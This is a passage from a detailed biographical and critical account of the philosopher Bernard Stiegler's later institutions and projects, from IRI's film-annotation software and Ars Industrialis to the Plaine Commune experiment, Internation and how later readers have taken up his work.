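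Users could share a band with a chosen group or with everyone, and others could alter it or lay it over their own. Users could also turn a band into a finished piece of criticism, called a "signed look". This might be a string of excerpts, two sequences playing side by side, or an essay with links that play the passages it discusses. Jean-Philippe Tessé made one about ghostly obsessions and the use of dissolves in Víctor Erice's films. A reader who doubts an argument like that can play the dissolves one after another and look for any that do not fit, whereas a reader of a printed review would have to trust the critic's memory or search the film.

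Stiegler hoped to turn viewing into criticism through annotation. He told Coursives that it would produce "scores" of films that people could study outside the film's running time, as musicians study a symphony without hearing it. The annotated film is also an unusual kind of tertiary retention, since it preserves one viewer's way of watching along with the film. The program shows where the cuts fall, but users have to decide which of them matter.

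Many of the software's functions resemble those of the library reading station, which had served scholars. IRI again began with experts but quickly took the software into schools. By 2009 it was running workshops for nearly 300 pupils from about ten schools in and around Paris, with support from the education ministry's film inspectors. During an exhibition on Erice and Abbas Kiarostami in 2007–08, classes visited the galleries, watched the films and annotated them using criteria they had chosen. They assembled sequences of shots and then made short films in response. Venues including the Cinémathèque française screened around twenty of these films.

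The University of Tokyo used a Japanese version of the software to study programmes from the archives of NHK, the public broadcaster. Others tried the software on a choreography by William Forsythe and on *Night and Fog*, Alain Resnais's documentary about the Nazi camps. Visitors to exhibitions could use audioguides and mobile phones to record comments, but both had defects, and by 2009 IRI was planning an internet version to avoid them.

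These figures, which come from the institute's own publicity, show that people in several countries used the program, but not that it made anyone a better critic. The pupils also had teachers, an exhibition, whole films to watch and the chance to shoot their own, any of which could have taught them to look more closely. A comparison with classes that did the same work on paper would have helped to isolate the software's effect, but the press kit mentions none.

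### An association with industrial partners

In August 2008 IRI became an association, legally separate from the Centre Pompidou. Its three founding members were the Centre Pompidou, the CCCB and Microsoft France. They presented it to the press on 14 May 2009, together with five new partners: the University of Tokyo, Goldsmiths College in London, the Paris design school ENSCI, the Institut Télécom and an art school in Biarritz-Anglet. According to the CCCB, Alcatel Bell Labs and France Télévisions joined later.

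In November 2007 Stiegler's institute, IRI, brought philosophers and companies together at a public conference, the first Entretiens du nouveau monde industriel ("conversations on the new industrial world"). IRI held it with ENSCI and Cap Digital, a cluster of digital businesses in the Paris region. It was about innovation by users, and the speakers included the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the designer John Maeda and people from Wikipedia, Sony and the electricity company EDF. The conference became annual and covered social networks in 2008 and the internet of things in 2009.

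Microsoft agreed to co-sponsor ten short projects over a year that had to fit IRI's research and run on Microsoft technology. In one of the first, design and engineering students invented ten-finger gestures for searching a library of dance films on the company's touch-sensitive table. The partners hoped that some projects would lead to start-ups.

Stiegler, a critic of the culture industry, had founded an institute with one of the largest software companies in the world. In the same press kit, he complained that commercial culture was teaching museum visitors to behave like audiences, and Josep Ramoneda, director of the CCCB, warned that cultural institutions must not become one more source of consumption.

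Stiegler argued that industry should change direction. Adorno had written about a system in which a few companies broadcast and everyone else received. Stiegler told Ballarini-Santonocito and Serres that digital networks were undermining this system because their users also produce information, and even the labels by which others find it. Such labels had come from central authorities for four thousand years, since the catalogues of Mesopotamian clay tablets. But he also called the networks formidable technologies of control, and in the same conversation recalled Plato's description of writing as a *pharmakon*, a remedy that can also be a poison. The press kit describes culture as a laboratory for a society that relies less on consumption and more on cooperation. Hui confirms that Stiegler did not oppose industry itself, only its short-term thinking and its focus on profit.

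The position follows from his argument at Compiègne for taking part in innovation. But taking part does not guarantee influence, as one of IRI's own proposals shows. In 2009 the institute and its partners sought public money for Cine Cast, which was to let film lovers share their annotations. The press kit describes its purpose as "above all industrial", and users of video-on-demand sites could have consulted the annotations only after renting the film. The amateurs' work would then have made a commercial catalogue more attractive. In Stiegler's favour, much of IRI's research drew on public programmes, so it did not depend on Microsoft alone, and nothing in the press kit suggests that the company influenced what he wrote.

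According to Luma's profile, Stiegler directed IRI from 2009 until December 2018 and then became its president. Hui must therefore mean the directorship when he writes that Stiegler retired from IRI in 2018. The 2009 date probably refers to the new association, since INA's notice for the January 2007 television report already calls Stiegler director.

IRI still describes itself as an independent legal entity. Its website lists research on digital methods of interpretation, how contributors categorise material, learning platforms and collaborative publishing. Its tools still include Lignes de temps, along with IconoLab for photographs and Renkan for mapping ideas. IRI tests some of them in Plaine Commune, north of Paris, where Stiegler started his last large project. The website's staff page is an unreliable guide to who runs the institute, because it names Olivier Landau as president and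 Puig as co-director but still lists Stiegler as director, years after his death. The conference he started has continued without him. Outgoing's events listing *Les entretiens du nouveau monde industriel 2025* gives that year's subject as artificial intelligence and its effects on knowledge and work, and places the meeting at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris on 17 December.

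## Ars Industrialis, the pharmakon.fr school and the last projects

Stiegler took his argument about technology into politics in 2005, while still director of IRCAM. He founded Ars Industrialis with George Collins, Marc Crépon, Catherine Perret and his wife Caroline Stiegler, a lawyer. The association campaigned for an industrial policy for "technologies of the spirit". Reference works usually date its founding to June, but Ars Industrialis' *Manifesto 2010* (2010) gives April. IRI, his institute at the Centre Pompidou, became the base for most of the projects that followed.

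### An industrial policy for the mind

The French word *esprit* means both mind and spirit, and the association's English texts use both. Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary*, a glossary of its terms, uses "technologies of the mind" for the broadcasting, telecommunications and computing systems that were then merging. The founders thought systems that shape their users' minds were too important to leave to companies seeking quick returns.

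In a 2006 interview with the philosopher Frédéric Neyrat, translated as *From Libidinal Economy to the Ecology of the Spirit* (Stiegler and Neyrat, 2012), Stiegler said that the world would only become more industrial, and he did not want less industry. He used "industry" to mean standardisation, economies of scale and calculation, which companies now applied to travel and even to feelings, whereas people who spoke of a post-industrial society were thinking of smoke and machines. He denied that standards destroy originality, and gave the example of the Greek alphabet, which became official in Athens in 403 BC and, in his view, helped a distinctive kind of citizenship to emerge. He wanted investment like that in the nineteenth-century railways, when capitalists asked the state to share costs they could not recover quickly enough, but he thought associations and NGOs might now do part of the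 state's job.

The urgency came from a theory about desire. In Stiegler's terms, a drive seeks satisfaction at once, while desire attaches itself to a particular person, work or aim and can wait. He thought people have to cultivate desire by putting off satisfaction, with the help of customs and institutions. He argued that marketing reduces desire to drive by attaching it to goods that buyers soon throw away. Since capitalism needs motivated workers and customers, he concluded that it was using up the desire it depended on, much as it used up oil fields. Moore, in *Crediting Stiegler* (2024), counts the claim that desire has to be made among Stiegler's most heavily criticised.

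In 2010 Ars Industrialis argued that events had confirmed its 2005 warning of an unprecedented economic crisis. It compared speculators, who no longer invest in anything for long, with consumers, who no longer keep anything, but this similarity does not show that consumerism caused the crash. Generation Online's *Unchained melodies of the new proletariat*, a critical review, objects that Stiegler paid little attention to 25 or 30 years of falling real wages in the West, or to growing consumption in China, India and Brazil.

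The association's main addition in 2010 was the economy of contribution. Its model was free software, whose users can study, alter and pass on the code, so producers and consumers are not separate groups. It hoped to see the same arrangement in farming cooperatives and in electricity grids where households both supply and draw power. It called for new policies on research, schools, taxation, culture, health and the media, including a health policy for addictions that don't involve drugs. Facebook had reached 500 million members that July, and the association conceded that behaviour on digital networks was often more compulsive than anything television had produced.

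Ars Industrialis held public debates at the Théâtre de la Colline in Paris and ran three standing workshops, according to Mingant's *Ars Industrialis, arsindustrialis.org* (2012), which puts membership at about 500. Moore's obituary of Stiegler in *Radical Philosophy* puts peak membership at more than 40,000. Mingant's figure dates from the time and better fits an association that, according to Moore, was funded by Stiegler's royalties. Moore's figure may include everyone who had signed up for news.

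Moore writes that Stiegler thought the mission had failed, along with the free software movement, because the big technology companies had grown too strong. Moore does not quote Stiegler on this, but he was a close collaborator and co-wrote a chapter of Stiegler's last book, so he had little reason to make the association look worse than it was.

### Pharmakon, proletarianisation and the smartphone

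Stiegler took the idea of the *pharmakon*, a remedy that can also be a poison, from Derrida's essay on the *Phaedrus*. In the interview *Elements of Pharmacology* (Stiegler, Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, 2024), he dates his own development of the concept to about 2000. He applied it to every technology, arguing that a society benefits from a technology by working out habits and rules for its use, and that without them the technology becomes toxic. The Greek word also meant a scapegoat, and Ars Industrialis kept that sense because people who mismanage a technology tend to blame someone else for the damage. The group accepted that a society might have to ban some technologies, and raised nuclear power as a possible case.

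The concept of the pharmakon gives little guidance by itself, since everything from flint to the internet is both remedy and poison. Proletarianisation is a more specific concept, the loss of knowledge that occurs when a skill passes into a machine and its users do not relearn it. Dillet's *Proletarianization, deproletarianization, and the rise of the amateur* distinguishes three forms in Stiegler's work. Producers lost their craft to the machines they tended. Consumers lost some of the knowledge of how to live, for instance when parents relied on television to keep children occupied. In the generalised form, even highly educated people cannot question the systems they work with. The 2010 manifesto's example is Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who supposedly admitted to having no theoretical knowledge of the finance he supervised. In fact, Greenspan admitted to Congress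 in 2008 only that he had found a flaw in his model of how markets work.

The smartphone illustrates both concepts. Stiegler told Neyrat that his phone held all his telephone numbers and that he no longer remembered them. Moore calls the phone a pharmakon because it saves time and overcomes distance but also weakens memory and detaches its owner from the surroundings. It proletarianises the owner only if no new knowledge replaces what he has handed over. Moore thinks this usually happens, because the average iPhone user cannot take off the back and find other uses for the device.

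But few pianists can build a piano, and nobody thinks the piano has deskilled them. A better test is whether long use makes a person more capable, as practising an instrument does. By that test, someone who only scrolls on a phone might lose skills, while someone who edits films on the same phone might gain them. This fits Stiegler's view that the outcome depends on habits and institutions, but it makes the sealed case less important than Moore suggests.

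### The school at Épineuil-le-Fleuriel

In September 2010 Stiegler opened a philosophy school, pharmakon.fr, at Épineuil-le-Fleuriel, a village in central France where his wife's family had a house. According to Moore, plans to turn the house into a school proved too ambitious. Stiegler instead ran a public course for people in the area, a doctoral seminar by video link and a summer academy. Moore dates the first academy to 2011, while Hui recalls going almost every summer from 2010.

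The course made few concessions to beginners. According to pharmakon.fr's *Académie d’été 2014* (2014), it had just spent its third consecutive year on Plato's *Republic*. IRI's *Protocole d’une pratique de catégorisation contributive* (2014) sets out a cycle for student participation in which volunteers took notes, the group developed shared meanings from them, and the students helped certify one another as peers. Stiegler hated the massive open online courses then in fashion, which he thought treated students as consumers, and this was his small-scale alternative.

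Up to eighty people came to the academy, and up to 2,000 followed it from elsewhere. They included students, researchers, artists and activists. Visitors camped around a medieval millpond, ate in return for voluntary contributions, and held discussions for ten hours a day in a disused concrete barn, with experimental art in the evenings. In 2015 Hui prepared a paper on Friedrich Schelling's idea of organic form and posted a draft with Digital Milieu's *Académie d’été 2015 de pharmakon.fr* (2015).

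Moore recalls that in one of the discussions in 2016, Stiegler berated visitors from Nuit debout, a movement protesting against changes to French employment law. He told them that they lacked gravity and were standing around without creating any new knowledge. The outburst was consistent with his politics, since he had told Neyrat ten years earlier that Ars Industrialis did not believe in resistance and wanted people to invent something instead.

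The last academy took place in July 2017. Moore writes that Stiegler ended the academies because he was tired of "philosophical tourists" and, above all, wanted to concentrate on a new project in Plaine Commune, north of Paris. pharmakon.fr's *Académie d’été 2017* (2017) supports this account. Stiegler limited the meeting to 25 people, including researchers from the new project, and devoted much of it to that project. Other participants came from a programme he had first planned to hold at Brown University in the United States. Moore reports that Stiegler later lost a stay at Brown planned for 2018 because of the bank robberies, although his criminal record had been expunged.

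### *Automatic Society* and its trial in Plaine Commune

*Automatic Society, 1: The Future of Work* (2015) applies the idea of proletarianisation to algorithms. In a related essay, *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler dates the new stage to 1993, when the World Wide Web began to let everyone read and write on networks. Companies could then record what people did, calculate what they were likely to do next, and put it in front of them before they had formed a wish of their own. Stiegler had similarly complained in 1985 that live broadcasting left audiences no time to interpret, but algorithms now supplied the response as well.

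He expected the same technology to eliminate a large share of jobs, and with them the wages that keep a consumer economy going. But he distinguished employment, which people do for a wage, from work, through which a person shapes something and learns by doing it. Moore gives the example of Amazon warehouse staff whose beepers keep them moving from item to item. They are employed, but they contribute almost nothing of their own. Stiegler argued that if machines took over such jobs, people could spend the time gained on work, provided society shared the proceeds.

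For this he proposed a contributory income, modelled on the French benefit scheme that pays performers and stage technicians between engagements once they have worked enough hours. People would receive it while they developed their knowledge, and would renew their right to it by periodically using that knowledge in a paid job. A universal basic income, by contrast, goes to everyone without conditions. *Relational Industry and The Economy of Contribution* (Stiegler, 2017) presents the contributor as the economic counterpart of the amateur in culture.

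The condition on the income is a problem because someone has to decide what counts as a contribution. Moore asks how to tell amateurs who do serious research from flat-earthers, who also collect evidence and hold conferences. Stiegler expected amateurs to consult experts, but Moore replies that they are not always willing or able to.

Plaine Commune, a group of towns in Seine-Saint-Denis, was to try the economy of contribution on a small scale. Plaine Commune is one of the most deprived and multicultural parts of France, and the organisers thought its jobs were especially vulnerable to automation. Stiegler's partners included national and local government, companies and banks. Families, businesses and community groups were to investigate local problems with academics and use digital tools to improve their towns. A research chair at the Maison des Sciences de l'Homme Paris Nord, a social-science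 centre, had five researchers in mid-2017, with ten hoped for by October. Pharmakon.fr's *Séminaire 2018* (2018) records that Stiegler's seminar became part of the chair's programme.

The most visible result is a clinic run by the child psychiatrist Marie-Claude Bossière, which tries to reduce the harm that too much screen time does to young children. The people involved realised that carers often hand a child a tablet because they are exhausted, so they started a local babysitting network. Moore contrasts this achievement with Stiegler's lofty plans for a decentralised digital society. The achievement is modest, but the method worked as intended, since contact with families changed the diagnosis and led to a remedy that no software designer would have proposed.

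Moore's two accounts of the project as a whole differ. In 2020 he wrote that it succeeded after early trouble with funding, court cases, political opportunism and half-hearted municipalities. In 2024 he reported that Stiegler had privately dismissed the experiment as a failure and blamed lack of money, politicians focused on the next election and a shortage of suitable projects. Moore suggests that Stiegler had not thought the idea through. Neither account mentions any resident receiving a contributory income or gives figures for jobs or skills, so there is no sign that the trial tested the main economic proposal.

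### Was Stiegler an alarmist?

Stiegler's books on screens and children's attention made some readers think he was a panic-monger, and others called him a Luddite. Moore answers that such critics overlook the alternatives he built. This rebuts the charge of Luddism, because Stiegler had been helping to design software since the library reading station. But someone who builds alternatives can still exaggerate the danger, so it doesn't rebut the charge of panic-mongering.

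In a 2006 interview with Neyrat, Stiegler accepted that his tone was alarmist but said it was justified, because the planet had not been in such a situation since the Second World War. He also described the destruction of desire as psychosis on a mass scale. As evidence, he said that psychiatrists at a conference in La Rochelle had told him they saw the same thing in their patients.

Some of his admirers had doubts about the later books. Jean-Hugues Barthélémy, a friend who valued the rigour of *Technics and Time*, complains that from about 2010 Stiegler coined many words without developing them into concepts. David-François Sebbah hears an "almost oracular tone". Moore, who introduces both essays, adds that the political books lack the close reading and depth of evidence that their claims need. In a 2018 book subtitled *L'immense régression*, Stiegler fervently denied being a catastrophist.

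### Internation and *Bifurquer*

Many of the new words came from thermodynamics. Alombert (2022), in *Pour une éco-critique de l’Entropocène*, explains the physics with a piece of burning coal, whose energy disperses as heat, smoke and ash and cannot be used again. Entropy measures the energy that has become unusable. Stiegler called the present age the "Entropocene" because he saw a similar dispersal in nature, minds and societies. A changing climate, for example, can put plants out of step with the insects that pollinate them, and media that constantly interrupt people scatter their attention. He called the opposite tendency "neganthropy" and looked for it in local knowledge. Scattered attention has no unit of measurement comparable to the one physicists use for the entropy of a gas. Alombert openly extends the term, which allows a comparison between fuel and attention but does not establish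 a law that governs both.

In September 2018, at the Serpentine Gallery in London, Stiegler started the project that became the Internation collective. He borrowed the name from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who in 1920 had written of an "internation", in which nations would cooperate without dissolving into one. More than fifty researchers took part, aiming to show how local economies of contribution could help answer the climate crisis. In December 2019 Ars Industrialis became the Association of Friends of the Thunberg Generation, in alliance with the French branches of Youth for Climate and Extinction Rebellion.

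The collective presented a draft of its work in Geneva in January 2020, the centenary of the League of Nations, which was founded on 10 January 1920 and had its seat in the city. Moore describes the anniversary as that of the United Nations, but the UN, the League's successor, dates only from 1945.

The book, *Bifurquer: il n'y a pas d'alternative*, came out that summer. The title is a call to branch off, and the subtitle turns Margaret Thatcher's slogan "there is no alternative" against the policies she defended with it. About two dozen people wrote the book with Stiegler. The English edition, *Bifurcate* (Stiegler, 2021), includes chapters on institutions, the design of deliberative technologies and the neurobiology of ecological collapse, the last by a group that includes Moore and Bossière. Stiegler told a friend that *Bifurquer* was the best book he had ever read. He was also drafting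 proposals for a worldwide network of "ecologically smart territories", one of them in the Galápagos. He died by suicide on 5 August 2020, although early notices gave the date as 6 August.

### Unpublished work and later readers

Stiegler left about ten unpublished books or parts of books. Moore lists a second volume of *Automatic Society* and two volumes on aesthetics among them. *Technics and Time*, whose third volume had appeared in 2001, has the most complicated history. By 2004 friends were reading drafts of a fourth volume, but it grew into a fifth, *Le Défaut qu'il faut*, which then needed another book before it to fill gaps in the argument. By 2018 Stiegler had made it the seventh. Hui says that the prison pages about the spiral were to become the seventh volume, so they probably belong to this manuscript. A draft now numbered as the fourth volume, on truth and "post-truth", exists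 in an English translation by Ross.

In April 2025 Presses universitaires de France published *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler*, a philosophical introduction to his thought by Anne Alombert, who had worked on his projects from 2013 to 2020. That August Bloomsbury published *Bernard Stiegler: Memories of the Future*, a collection of essays with the same title as his 1987 exhibition. The bookseller Akademika's list of contents includes chapters by Puig on digital technologies, Maël Montévil on Plaine Commune and Alombert on Internation. All three had worked with Stiegler, so an evaluation of Plaine Commune by outsiders would be useful.

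The Italian journal *Etica & Politica* also devoted an issue to Stiegler in 2025, with essays that compare him with Derrida, Don Ihde and Günther Anders. In *Bernard Stiegler. Towards a Philosophy of Technology*, the issue's editor, Vignola (2025), argues that Stiegler helps philosophers think critically about artificial intelligence. Following the philosopher Carlo Sini, Vignola objects that most discussion of AI treats technology as an addition to a human nature that was already complete. If Stiegler was right that tools helped make people human, one has to ask both what AI will do to people as they are now and what sort of people will grow up with it.

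In an essay that Moore quotes, Alombert raises a more immediate worry. She argues that once people cannot trust any image or text, they may lose the possibility of reading, and online publishing may become a place of general disbelief. Moore takes the term "artificial stupidity", which Stiegler used in 2018, as a forecast of generative AI. It was one only in a broad sense, since Stiegler was describing what happens when people hand over their judgement to any automatic system. In 2025–26 Alombert taught a seminar on the second volume of *Technics and Time*. Université Paris 8's *Brochure enseignements licence master philosophie 2025-2026* (2025) describes the seminar as leading from technological disorientation to digital disruption. She and the economist Gaël Giraud also gave an interview, *Entretien avec Anne Alombert et Gaël Giraud* (Alombert, Giraud and Pontoizeau, 2026), for a journal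 issue on the political psychology of AI.

Since January 2026 readers have also been able to search Stiegler's seminars online. Michel Blanchut transcribed hundreds of hours of them, and Épokhè, an association that preserves the recordings, helped turn the transcripts into a website, which the Institute of Network Cultures introduces in *Search the Pharmakon Seminars of Bernard Stiegler* (2026). Visitors can look up an author or a concept, watch the session beside the text and add notes that others can read. The site's editor was struck by how much of Stiegler's philosophy came from rereading familiar texts in the light of recent events.
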